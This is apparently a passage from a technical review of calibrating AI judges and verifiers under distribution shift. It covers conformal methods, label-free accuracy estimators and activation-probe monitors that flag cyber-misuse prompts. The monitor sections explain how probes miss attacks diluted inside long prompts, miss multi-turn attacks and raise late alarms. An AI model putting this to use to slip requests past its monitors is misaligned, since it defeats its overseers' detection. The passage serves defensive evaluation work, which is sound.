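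Range-GRPO contains a loop of this kind. Its calibration errors help set the rewards, the rewards change the model, and the method then applies the same calibration errors to the changed model's answers. Updating the calibration weights corrects for the new mix of features but not for the new answers' dependence on the calibration data. With hundreds of calibration answers the effect may be small, but the standard guarantee does not cover it. A calibration set that played no part in training would remove the dependence.

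There is also no loop when a fixed reward model picks the best of N answers and the calibration data did not influence that reward model. A developer then knows the density ratio, which is the best-of-N density from earlier, w = N·u^(N−1). Here u is the share of possible answers that score below the given one. Estimating u requires more sampled answers to each calibration question but no more labels.

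With these weights, an ordinary calibration set becomes less useful as optimisation increases. When the reward model picks the best of N answers, n calibration answers have an effective sample size of roughly n(2N − 1) ÷ N². For a thousand calibration answers, that is about 121 at best-of-16 and about 4 at best-of-512. At best-of-512, most of the selected answers would get infinite intervals at a 90% target. Grading 100 answers that the reward model had each selected from 512 would be far more informative than reweighting the thousand.

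### Shifts that weights cannot correct

Reweighting changes how much each old case counts but not its label. If an expert starts marking more strictly but the mix of answers stays the same, all the weights are 1 and the threshold doesn't move. Guaranteeing coverage under every possible change in how cases are labelled (conditional shift) would make the output nearly useless. Shihab and Afrin prove that a method with guaranteed 90% coverage under any conditional shift must return at least 1.8 of 2 labels on average, so it can give a single verdict on at most about a fifth of cases, unless it sometimes returns an empty set.

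Reweighting cannot make up for inputs that never occur in the source data. If the calibration set comes from a population with no organic chemistry questions, we cannot learn how often the verifier is wrong about organic chemistry by reweighting the other questions. With the true weights, the method is still safe, because such an input has infinite weight and gets an infinite interval, as Lei and Candès note. But an estimated weight is usually finite, and capping makes it smaller still. The capped interval can then look like one for a familiar question, so anyone who caps weights should also keep the uncapped weight and abstain when it is too large.

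A verifier can also change its output on the same question. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, point out that if the questions stay the same but the surrounding context changes the model's scores, then w(x) = 1 for every question, and weighted conformal prediction reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. Updating the judge or rewriting the prompt has the same effect. In these cases the old labels are still correct, but the old errors were measured before the verifier changed. If the developer can reproduce the change, they can rerun the verifier on the old labelled cases under the new conditions and compute a new threshold from the new errors. This takes computing time but no new labels.

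## Moving a judge to a new task with few or no labels

When a judge moves from one task to another, such as from maths answers to summaries, the questions change, so rerunning it on the old cases is not enough. If the developer has no labels for the new task, the cheapest option is to correct the judge's confidence using the old task's labels and hope the correction carries over. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this with thirteen judges, eight tasks and 1,176 transfers. (The same two researchers developed CS-WCP.)

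Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a language model's answer, and scored the model's answer from 0 to 1 for correctness. The tasks included school maths, code, summaries, reading comprehension and several kinds of factual questions. In each transfer, Afrin and Shihab fitted a correction to one judge's scores on one task and applied it to the same judge's scores on another. The main experiment used eight open-weight judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters and eight tasks, which gives 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 transfers. Afrin and Shihab repeated the experiment with answers from a second model, and also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

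The two main corrections change a score's odds, s ÷ (1 − s). Temperature scaling raises the odds to the power 1/T. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, so with T = 2 the odds become 3 and the score becomes 0.75. Any T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. Platt scaling raises the odds to a power a and then multiplies them by a constant, so it can also raise or lower all the scores together. Neither correction changes the order of the answers if a is positive.

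The measure of success was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's score and the true label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Lower is better. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the corrected scores had a worse Brier score on the new task than the raw scores. The table covers the 448 main transfers.

| Correction | Labels used | Mean Brier score | Harm rate |
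|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.414 | – |
| Platt, transferred | 24 from the old task | 0.362 | 0.34 |
| Temperature, transferred | 24 from the old task | 0.267 | 0.13 |
| Platt, refitted | 16 from the new task | 0.278 | 0.12 |
| Temperature, refitted | 16 from the new task | 0.243 | 0.09 |

Afrin and Shihab emphasise the contrast between harm rates of 0.34 for transferred Platt scaling and 0.09 for refitted temperature scaling. Most of that difference comes from the choice of method, because transferred temperature scaling had a harm rate of 0.13. Refitting helped Platt scaling a lot, but the 95% intervals for transferred and refitted temperature scaling overlap almost completely. Platt scaling probably transfers worse because its constant depends on how common correct answers were on the old task. In about a fifth of the fits, the slope was close to zero, so every answer on the new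 task got almost the same score.

A judge that gave every answer 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25. The small judges' raw Brier scores were much worse than 0.25, and even the best correction made them only slightly better than it. Much of the improvement may therefore come from moving overconfident scores towards 0.5. The stronger judges give better evidence for refitting. For the four larger open-weight judges, transferred Platt scaling raised the Brier score from 0.299 to 0.317 and did harm in 55% of transfers, while refitting on 16 labels lowered it to 0.181. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern, though it is only one judge. Its raw Brier score of 0.232 rose to 0.284 with the transferred correction and fell to 0.180 with refitting, which never did harm.

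Each task in the experiment had only 40 items, and each final test used 24 of them, so some of the measured harm must be due to chance. The answers came from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. For summaries and one set of factual questions, the labels depended on word overlap with a reference text, and a small language model labelled the borderline cases, which included 65% of the summaries. When Afrin and Shihab replaced that model's labels with a fixed cut-off, only 32.5% of the summary labels stayed the same.

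They also tried reweighting the old cases by estimated density ratios. The classifier typically told the two tasks' questions apart perfectly, and after capping, nearly all the old cases had the same weight. The result was the same as ordinary Platt scaling, with a harm rate of 0.34. The effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24 only because the weights were nearly equal, although a value that high would normally be a good sign.

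### Equal accuracy gaps, opposite outcomes

A developer with a few labels from the new task might use them to measure the accuracy gap, the difference between the two tasks in the share of answers that are correct. This gap doesn't show whether the judge's high scores go to the correct answers, so a large gap alone may not be a good reason to distrust the old correction.

Suppose that 70% of answers are correct on the old task and 50% are correct on each of two new tasks, A and B. On both new tasks, the judge gives half the answers a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. On task A, 90% of the high-scoring answers and 10% of the low-scoring ones are correct, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. On task B, 10% of the high-scoring answers and 90% of the low-scoring ones are correct, so every score is off by 0.8. The gap between the old and new tasks in the share of correct answers is 20 percentage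 points in both cases. Afrin and Shihab's proof uses a similar example in which the gap is zero and the calibration errors are 0 and 0.5.

In the main experiment, the correlation between the gap and the change in Brier score from Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. It fell to 0.09 with the second model's answers. Computing both the gap and the outcome from the same labels would have made the correlation look stronger, at 0.44. With both sets of answers, the judge's raw Brier score on 16 labels from the new task was a better predictor of its corrected score.

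The gap can still prove that a correction has failed. If 50% of the answers are correct but the average corrected score is 0.65, the calibration error must be at least 0.15. Afrin and Shihab turn this into a test that rejects a correction when

accuracy gap − change in mean score − mismatch on the old task − margin > tolerance

The mismatch is the difference between the mean score and the share of correct answers on the old task, and the margin allows for sampling error. With 16 labels from each task, the margin is about 2.7, but the gap cannot exceed 1, so the test can never reject anything. With 1,024 labels from each task, the margin is 0.33. At a tolerance of 0.10, the test then caught only 13% of the bad corrections in simulated data and made no false rejections.

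A developer with labels from the new task can avoid part of this weakness by comparing the share of correct answers with the mean score on that task, without involving the old one. By the same formula for sampling error, this would cut the margin at 1,024 labels to about 0.11. The test would still miss the problem on task B, where the individual scores are wrong but average to the right value.

### Two worlds that look the same

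Without labels, no method can guarantee good calibration on a new task unless it makes some assumption about that task. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two imaginary worlds. In both, every case in the new task looks the same and gets the same raw score from the judge, but 25% of the answers are correct in one world and 75% in the other.

A procedure that uses only old labels and new unlabelled cases receives the same input in both worlds, so it must return the same corrected score, q. Its calibration error is |q − 0.25| in one world and |q − 0.75| in the other. These errors sum to at least 0.5, so at least one is 0.25 or more. Choosing q = 0.5 minimizes the larger error, and the score is then wrong by 0.25 in both worlds. If the shares are 0% and 100%, the same argument gives a bound of 0.5.

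Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a related result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with perfect knowledge of the old task and of the new inputs, no one can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new task unless the assumptions fix the probability of each label for each input.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

The case for label-free estimators is that their assumptions are often close to true in practice. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, which sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled source cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. The share of new cases above the same threshold is the estimate of accuracy on the new data. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of the source cases, and the threshold is 0.7 because 80% of the source cases have a confidence above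 that. If only 65% of the new cases do, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

The method assumes that wrong verdicts above the threshold are exactly as common as right verdicts below it, in both the old and new data. If so, the two cancel out and the estimate is correct. If the judge stays confident but becomes wrong more often, the estimate will be too high.

With its best settings, the average error was 0.8 percentage points on new versions of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. But the average error was 18.3 points on one dataset whose new photographs showed kinds of objects that were not in the training data. A completely new task for a judge may be more like the dataset with new kinds of objects.

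Another approach uses several models. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, build on the earlier finding that models' accuracies on new data often follow a straight line when plotted against their accuracies on old data. They found that the rate at which two neural networks agree often follows nearly the same line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(rate on old data) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches rates near 0 and 1. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can find a and b from agreement and then apply the line to a model's known accuracy on the old data. With a = 0.8 and b = −0.2, a model that was 90% accurate on the old data would be about 80% accurate on the new.

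The method assumes that accuracy and agreement follow the same line. This can be partly checked without labels, because when agreement rates don't follow a line, accuracies usually don't either. On images of cancer tissue from different hospitals, a line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement and 26% of the variation in accuracy. But even when agreement closely follows a line, accuracy may not follow the same one. In the two imaginary worlds, the models could agree equally often while their accuracy differed.

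### How the estimators fare on language models

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares the two methods on fine-tuned language models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families. In most of the tests, models trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages answered questions about passages from other sources. In the last row, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true score.

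| New data | Agreement on the line | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 3.6% | 24.4% |
| Reddit posts | 3.6% | 19.1% |
| New York Times articles | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| New Wikipedia articles | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.9% | 6.3% |

Agreement usually did much better, but fine-tuned copies of one model had to start with different random weights in their final layer. When only the order of the training data differed, the copies agreed too often, and the error on Reddit posts rose from 3.5% to 9.6% in a separate test. Agreement also failed to give reliable predictions for models without fine-tuning. This is a serious limit for AI judges, since many developers prompt a general-purpose model instead of fine-tuning one.

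In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) tested average thresholded confidence on nine language models and ten sets of maths and science questions. The median error of the estimates ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points depending on the confidence score, and the best score was the highest uncertainty at any point in the answer. An error of 8 points is small enough to rank tasks by difficulty but too large to enforce a 10% error limit, because a task with an estimated error rate of 10% could easily have a true rate of 2% or 18%.

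They also trained small classifiers to predict correctness from several uncertainty measures, then averaged the predictions over each set of questions to estimate accuracy. The median error was 20 to 27 points, depending on the model, with labels from one set, and 6 to 16 with labels from four. Labelling a wider variety of old tasks can therefore help on a new one. In one configuration, estimates of average accuracy were good even where the classifier could barely separate right answers from wrong ones, so such an estimate can show that a task is hard without showing which verdicts to accept.

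*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers another label-free method, an estimator that adjusts for a judge's known error rates. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and it accepts 55% of the new answers, the estimated share of correct answers is (0.55 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 50%. In simulations, this kind of estimator stayed unbiased when the share of correct answers changed, as long as the judge's two acceptance rates did not. Afrin and Shihab's results suggest that constant acceptance rates are a poor assumption across tasks, since a correction based on label shift did harm in 49% of their main transfers.

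Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, train a second model to predict the right correction from a few unlabelled examples of a new topic. This helps if the new topic resembles those the second model learned from. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates models using agreement instead of labels. When the language of the questions changed, the method's calibration error averaged 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own token probabilities. But the paper notes that the method's guarantee no longer holds under such a shift.

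Agreement is also weaker evidence when judges share mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on a benchmark where they were 91–93% accurate. Although these judges come from different companies, the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models tend to agree more when both are wrong.

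On a second benchmark, about safety, the three judges' average accuracy was only 71%, and the correlation was 0.60. These figures imply that two equally accurate judges would agree on about 94% of cases in the first benchmark and 84% in the second. Agreement would fall by 10 percentage points while accuracy fell by 21. Even on the stretched scale that Baek and colleagues use, agreement falls about a third less than accuracy, so an accuracy estimate based on agreement would probably be too high. Mixing stronger and weaker judges might help, since the correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07 on the first benchmark. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure shared errors.

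### Promising both accuracy and a minimum answer rate

A judge that abstains on nearly everything can have a low accepted-error rate, but it saves almost no work. An operator may therefore require a minimum answer rate in addition to an estimate of accuracy.

Kamath (2020), in *Selective Prediction Under Domain Shift for Question Answering*, studied this trade-off in a model trained on questions from one source and tested on a mix of questions from that source and another. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions. Kamath trained a second model, called a calibrator, to predict when the first would be wrong. Its training data combined held-back questions from the first source with questions from a third source not used in the test. With the calibrator, the system could answer 56% of questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% when it used the model's own probabilities.

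The calibrator helped most when its extra training questions came with passages similar to those in the test. The extra data also helped more when Kamath trained the calibrator on it than when she trained the question-answering model on it. But she measured the 56% using test labels, and the figure may differ for questions from another source.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, ask when a system can promise in advance that at most a share α of its accepted answers will be wrong and that it will answer at least a share β of new cases. They assume covariate shift and a known upper limit on the density ratio. Their procedure needs labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases:

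- Fix a list of confidence thresholds in advance.
- For each threshold, estimate the answer rate by counting how many target cases pass it. Subtract a margin for sampling error and check that the result is at least β.
- Take the source cases that pass. Add (1 − α) for each wrong answer and subtract α for each right one, multiplying each by its density ratio. Check that the average over the source cases is below zero by a sufficient margin.
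- If several thresholds pass both checks, choose the one with the highest guaranteed answer rate. If none does, refuse to make the promise.

The unlabelled cases thus support the promise about the answer rate, and the labelled ones support the promise about errors. How many the procedure needs depends on how ambitious the promise is. Let β* be the highest answer rate possible with at most a share α of errors, and let s = β* − β be the slack. Let κ be the amount by which the error rate among borderline cases exceeds α. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the requirements are

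labelled source cases ∝ β ÷ (κs)²

unlabelled target cases ∝ β ÷ s²

Suppose the highest possible answer rate is 70%. Promising 65% instead of 60% halves the slack, so it takes about four times as much labelled and unlabelled data. If α is 10% and borderline cases are wrong 30% of the time, then κ = 0.2, and the promise requires 1 ÷ 0.2² = 25 times as much labelled data as unlabelled data, again ignoring constants.

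These rates are achievable with known density ratios. Liu and colleagues prove that if the developer knows only an upper limit on the ratios, then for any amount of data there is a situation in which the promise is achievable but every valid procedure refuses at least half the time. Their usable version therefore estimates one ratio for each of a few groups of inputs, as CS-WCP does, and adds a further margin for errors in these estimates. It assumes that the density ratio is constant within each group.

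In 1,024 simulated settings, the version with known density ratios could provide the guarantee in 583, and the usable version in only 8. Neither version's guarantee failed in any of the repeated runs. A naive method that treated the estimates as correct gave guarantees in all 1,024 settings, and they often failed.

In one setting, the version with known ratios needed 16,384 samples to succeed every time, while the usable version, which estimates them, needed 1,048,576, or 64 times as many. Estimating the ratios doesn't account for all of this increase, because the two versions also differed in other details. With about a million samples, the usable version always succeeded with four groups, succeeded 72% of the time with eight, and never succeeded with sixteen. Using fewer groups reduces the number of samples needed, but it also makes it less plausible that the density ratio is constant within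 each group.

### Whether a refusal is useful

Liu and colleagues also tried the usable version on real questions. The labelled cases came from SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia passages, and the new cases came from NewsQA, which has questions about news articles. They required an answer rate of at least 60% with at most 10% errors. The method refused in all 1,000 runs with Llama-3-8B and all 1,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

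The refusals were correct. When the researchers later used labels for the NewsQA questions, they estimated that Llama could answer at most 5.0% of them at a 10% error rate, and DeepSeek at most 20.9%. The naive method reported success with Llama in 99.9% of runs, but 27.8% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

However, the refusal is very weak evidence that the promise was impossible, because the usable version refuses almost every time, even when the promise is achievable. A rule that always refused would have done just as well on NewsQA. In the simulations, the version with known ratios succeeded in 583 settings, so the promise was achievable in at least those. The usable version succeeded in only 8 settings overall, so it refused in nearly 99% of those 583.

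The method reports which check failed. If no threshold passed the check on the answer rate, collecting more unlabelled cases may help, and these are usually cheap. On NewsQA, some thresholds passed that check but none passed the check on errors. The refusal alone doesn't show whether there were too few labelled source cases, in which case more might help, or the model made too many mistakes, in which case only a better model or a weaker guarantee would.

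A few labels from the new task can show that a threshold is failing. If an operator had labelled 50 of the answers that the naive method accepted from Llama, about 14 would have been wrong. If the true error rate were 10%, fewer than one in 1,000 samples of that size would contain 14 or more errors. The operator would know that collecting more source data could not make that threshold reliable. Labels from the new task can also support a statistical guarantee, because cases drawn from it at random are exchangeable with those that follow. For the test in *Trust or Escalate*, as few as 22 accepted cases can be enough.

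## A misuse monitor for Gemini that missed attacks in long prompts

Labels from a new environment help only if they cover the conditions under which the verifier fails. In January 2026, a team at Google DeepMind published tests of monitors that read the prompts sent to Gemini, Google's language model, and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. One monitor had an overall error of only 3.53%, a weighted average over nine test sets, but it missed 10.0% of the attacks in short prompts and 87.9% of those in long prompts.

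### How an activation probe works

Most of these monitors were activation probes. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, called activations. These numbers carry information about what the text means, and a probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one property from them, such as whether a request is harmful. The Gemini probes worked as follows:

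- Gemini processes the prompt as usual, and the probe reads the activations from a layer halfway through the model.
- A linear function or a small neural network turns each token's activations into a score.
- The probe combines the token scores into one score for the whole prompt.
- If that score exceeds a threshold, the probe raises an alarm.

Probes take little extra compute because they reuse activations the language model has already computed, whereas a second language model acting as the monitor would have to process the whole text again. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 parameters that monitors Beam, a Reflection AI model that uses about 23 billion parameters for each token.

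In practice, running the probe on the same chips as Beam still reduced the output rate by 4.8% with 64 users at once, and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had its own chip, the output rate fell by only 0.6%.

### Tests on conditions missing from training

The Google DeepMind team trained the probes on 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. Except in one experiment, the training data contained no long prompts. To create long test prompts, the team combined short requests with large amounts of code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

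The short harmless prompts also came from different Google products in training and testing. The test included only coding requests, while the validation set, which the team used to choose thresholds, included none. Other test sets contained multi-turn conversations, attempts to evade detection, and harmless cybersecurity questions that looked like attacks.

The team trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. The table shows some of the results, with a prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for comparison.

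| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Maximum over tokens (20 heads) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.14% |
| Maximum over windows (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
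| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

An ordinary test would have given no reason to avoid the attention probe. On public datasets where training and test examples came from the same source, it had the highest median AUROC of all the designs, at 0.983, though only by a tiny margin.

### How averaging dilutes an attack

The linear probe in the table averages the token scores. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens, each scoring +10, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a 1,000-token prompt, the average is

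(100 × 10 − 900 × 1) ÷ 1,000 = +0.1

With a threshold of 0, the probe flags the prompt. But in a 100,000-token prompt, the attack tokens, which still score +10, are averaged with 99,900 others. The average is about −0.99, almost the same as for a prompt with no attack.

An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. It computes a relevance aᵢ as well as a score vᵢ for each token, and combines them as

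score = sum of (e^aᵢ × vᵢ) ÷ sum of e^aᵢ

A probe can have several such "heads", each with its own learned relevance and score. Weighting only delays dilution. Suppose each attack token in the example gets 50 times the weight of an ordinary one. The score is then +8.3 in the 1,000-token prompt but −0.48 in the 100,000-token prompt, because the ordinary tokens together still outweigh the attack. Training only on short prompts does not push a probe to learn the much larger weights that long prompts require.

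Taking a maximum removes the dilution. If the probe averages the scores within each window of 100 tokens and reports the highest average, a window that contains the whole attack scores +10 however long the prompt is.

Taking the maximum creates a different problem, because a longer prompt gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose each harmless window has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A prompt with 10 windows then causes a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and a prompt with 9,000 windows about 59% of the time. The probe that took a maximum over individual tokens caught every long attack but flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts. A similar probe with fewer heads flagged only 7.8%.

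The selected probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window and then takes the maximum over the windows. One odd token affects a window's average less than it would affect a maximum over single tokens, which may explain why this probe flagged only 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

### How the overall error hid the failure

The overall error weighted some kinds of mistake more heavily than others. False alarms on ordinary harmless prompts had a weight of 50, because real attacks are rare and the team wanted almost no false alarms on normal traffic. False alarms on harmless cybersecurity prompts had a weight of 2. The method description gives missed attacks a weight of 5, but the published totals match a weight of 2.

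With a weight of 2 for missed attacks, the weights of the nine test sets add up to 114. The attention probe missed 87.9% of long attacks, which accounted for about 1.5 percentage points of its 3.53% overall error (2 × 87.9% ÷ 114). Flagging 3.5% of harmless long prompts would have added as much. With the stated weight of 5 for missed attacks, the overall error would have been about 7.3%.

Overall error also gave a misleading comparison between the attention probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller language model. Flash-Lite missed 55.4% of long attacks, far fewer than the probe, but its overall error was slightly higher, at 3.71%.

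No fixed set of weights would suit every use. If 2% of attacks come in long prompts, the attention probe misses 11.5% of all attacks. If half do, it misses 49%. A reader can calculate both figures from the separate miss rates for long and short prompts, but not from the 3.53% alone.

### Three remedies

Changing how the probe combines token scores reduced the share of long attacks it missed from 87.9% to 3.0%, without any long prompts in training. Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced the share to 1.3% but took 22 times the computing resources. The activations of prompts with up to a million tokens did not fit in the chips' memory, so the team had to keep moving data in and out.

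The third remedy, a cascade like the one in *Trust or Escalate*, had the probe defer prompts with middling scores to a language model. It worked best when the probe deferred about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although one passage in the appendix gives the share as 3%. Deferring more increased the error, because the probe was right about some prompts that Flash misjudged. The team chose the best share using the test results, so its advantage may be slightly overstated.

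Dilution still needs to be fixed before adding a cascade. In the earlier example, an averaging probe gives the long attack a score of −0.99, close to that of a completely harmless prompt. A system that defers only when the score is near the threshold would not send this attack to the language model.

The differences between the best methods are uncertain. The team estimated what would happen if it trained another 100 versions of each probe and again picked the best. The selected design would beat the plain attention probe more than 99.6% of the time, but it would beat a design found by AlphaEvolve only 51% of the time. AlphaEvolve is a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them. In the comparison of cascades, most of the error bars overlapped.

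The test set of long attacks also seems to have been small. All but one of the miss rates in the main results are multiples of 1/231, which suggests that it contained 231 prompts and that the selected probe missed 7. If so, the probe's true miss rate could plausibly be from 1.5% to 6%, so the difference between 3.0% and 1.3% is weak evidence that training on long prompts works better.

The selected probe handled long prompts, but it still missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. No method the team tested solved the problem of deliberate evasion.

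### A later probe trained on long sessions

Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on sessions of up to 221,000 tokens, in which a language model used tools to carry out tasks. The probe is recurrent, so it updates a fixed-size memory after each token instead of averaging over the whole session. It still became less accurate as the preceding text got longer, as did every other monitor they tested. Length may not be the only cause, because the longer sessions also differed in content, and only 29 sessions had more than 128,000 tokens before the part being judged.

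They set the threshold so that the probe would flag 5% of harmless sessions in a mixed validation set. They then tested the probe at that threshold on each source of data separately, and on SWE-chat, a further collection of real coding sessions. Gray Swan and Handshake are companies that supplied test data.

| Source | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All main test data | 94.1% | 5.4% |
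| Generated by automated testing | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| SWE-chat | – | 0.6% |

The false-alarm rate on the combined data was almost exactly the 5% target, but it varied more than thirtyfold between sources. The Gray Swan figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points, but even the rate on deployment data was almost three times the rate on synthetic data. A developer who tested only on synthetic sessions would therefore have greatly underestimated the false-alarm rate on the deployment data.

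The share of harmful sessions caught also doesn't measure how early the alarm came. In 28% of harmful sessions, the first alarm came after the first harmful part had ended, and in another 6% there was no alarm. A late alarm is still useful for reviewing accounts, but it may not come in time to block an action.

### Which changes probes survive

Probes are robust to small numerical differences in a model's activations. These differences arise from how many requests a server processes together and how precisely it stores numbers, because these settings change the rounding errors. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes under some of these settings and tested them under others. When the probes read the end of a prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed.

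When they read the twentieth token of the model's answer, 2.8% of verdicts changed. Nearly all of these changes occurred where rounding had led the model to choose a different word, after which the two runs continued with different text. In those cases 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where the recorded tokens matched. Accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points, because about as many verdicts became right as became wrong. Comparing verdicts case by case therefore reveals instability that can't be seen from accuracy alone. However, the tasks were easy (judging film reviews and detecting spam), and the models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters. More verdicts might change on a harder task, where more cases lie close to the threshold.

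Probes can also still work when a prompt's wording changes, at least when only one change is made at a time. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave language models a list of eight items, each paired with a task, followed by distracting text, and then asked for the task paired with one item. They used a probe to predict the right answer from the model's activations, and treated disagreement between the probe and the model's answer as a sign of error. They measured how much better this signal separated right answers from wrong ones than the model's confidence did.

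They trained a probe for each of six models and did not update it afterwards. When only one thing changed (the vocabulary, the distracting prose or the amount of distraction), the probe kept its advantage on all six models, by an average of 0.100 AUROC. When two of these changes were combined, the probe lost its advantage on one model, OLMoE-1B-7B. On that model it was ahead by 0.03 to 0.09 under each single change, but behind by 0.08 under one combination and 0.15 under another. This is one model on an artificial task, but it shows that a probe can pass separate tests and still fail a combined one.

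Changes of subject and source reduce accuracy more. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise situations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They tested the probes on six outside datasets. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model 55%. Live traffic may be even harder to classify, because the researchers removed ambiguous conversations from the test sets.

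Adding just 32 labelled examples from the new data noticeably improved the probes. With more examples, they eventually outperformed the best prompted language model. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples.

In these tests, averaging and attention generally worked better than taking a maximum, the opposite of the result for long Gemini prompts. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation, whereas a cyberattack request can occupy a small part of a prompt. The best way to combine token scores therefore depends on the task as well as input length.

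A probe for a robot also transferred poorly to a new kind of disturbance. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of a robot model's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut the model's success rate on simulated tasks from 57% to 17%. They trained a probe to recognise the moments shortly before a failure. It achieved an AUROC of 0.972 with the rectangle but only 0.689 when they shifted the image instead. Even 0.972 may overstate how well the probe would work in new situations, because the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed.

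The robot probe also had a low warning rate per step but a high rate per task. On undisturbed images, warnings were active for 2.6% of steps, but the probe issued 3.3 separate warnings per task. Some may have been justified, since the robot failed 43 of 100 undisturbed tasks in the main test. An operator who has to respond to every warning would still care more about the number per task.

### Choosing test sets by deployment condition

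A developer can start by listing how deployment will differ from training: longer inputs, more turns, new sources of traffic, different subjects or a new version of the monitored model. Each condition needs both harmful and harmless test cases. The 20-head probe missed no long attacks and the attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts, so each would have looked perfect if tested only on those prompts.

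Test sets should also come from sources that are not in the training data. In a random split of one dataset, the test cases share the style and vocabulary of the training cases, so a probe can score well by recognising the dataset. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, avoid this by training on 12 of 13 safety benchmarks and testing on the remaining one, repeating this for each benchmark. They cite an earlier study in which AUROC was 8 to 16 percentage points lower with this method than with ordinary cross-validation.

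Their results also show why a developer should look at each dataset separately. They tried adding short instructions after a user's prompt to help a probe classify it. With Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model to read the message carefully lowered the average AUROC by only 0.4 points, but AUROC fell from 83 to 63 on one dataset and rose on others. An instruction to classify the message raised the average by almost 4 points, even when the class names were "A" and "B".

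The OLMoE result suggests that the most likely combinations of conditions need their own tests. For a coding assistant, one such combination might be a long conversation about a large repository. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because five conditions with three levels each give 243 combinations. A developer can prioritize those that are common in real traffic or where a mistake would be especially serious, and use tests on live traffic to find combinations they missed.

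Each test set must also be large enough for the error rate it is meant to check. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate on long prompts is below 1% takes about 300 independent harmless long prompts with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Short prompts do not count toward either total. Both totals come from the same calculation that required 22 error-free cases in *Trust or Escalate*.

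## Detecting that a deployed verifier's data have changed

Test sets cover only the conditions a developer thought to include, so someone also has to notice when live traffic changes. The simplest tool is a two-sample test, which compares a batch of new inputs with a batch of old ones and gives a p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if both batches came from the same source. Because it compares whole batches, it can detect changes that per-input unfamiliarity scores would miss, such as twice as many questions on a familiar subject.

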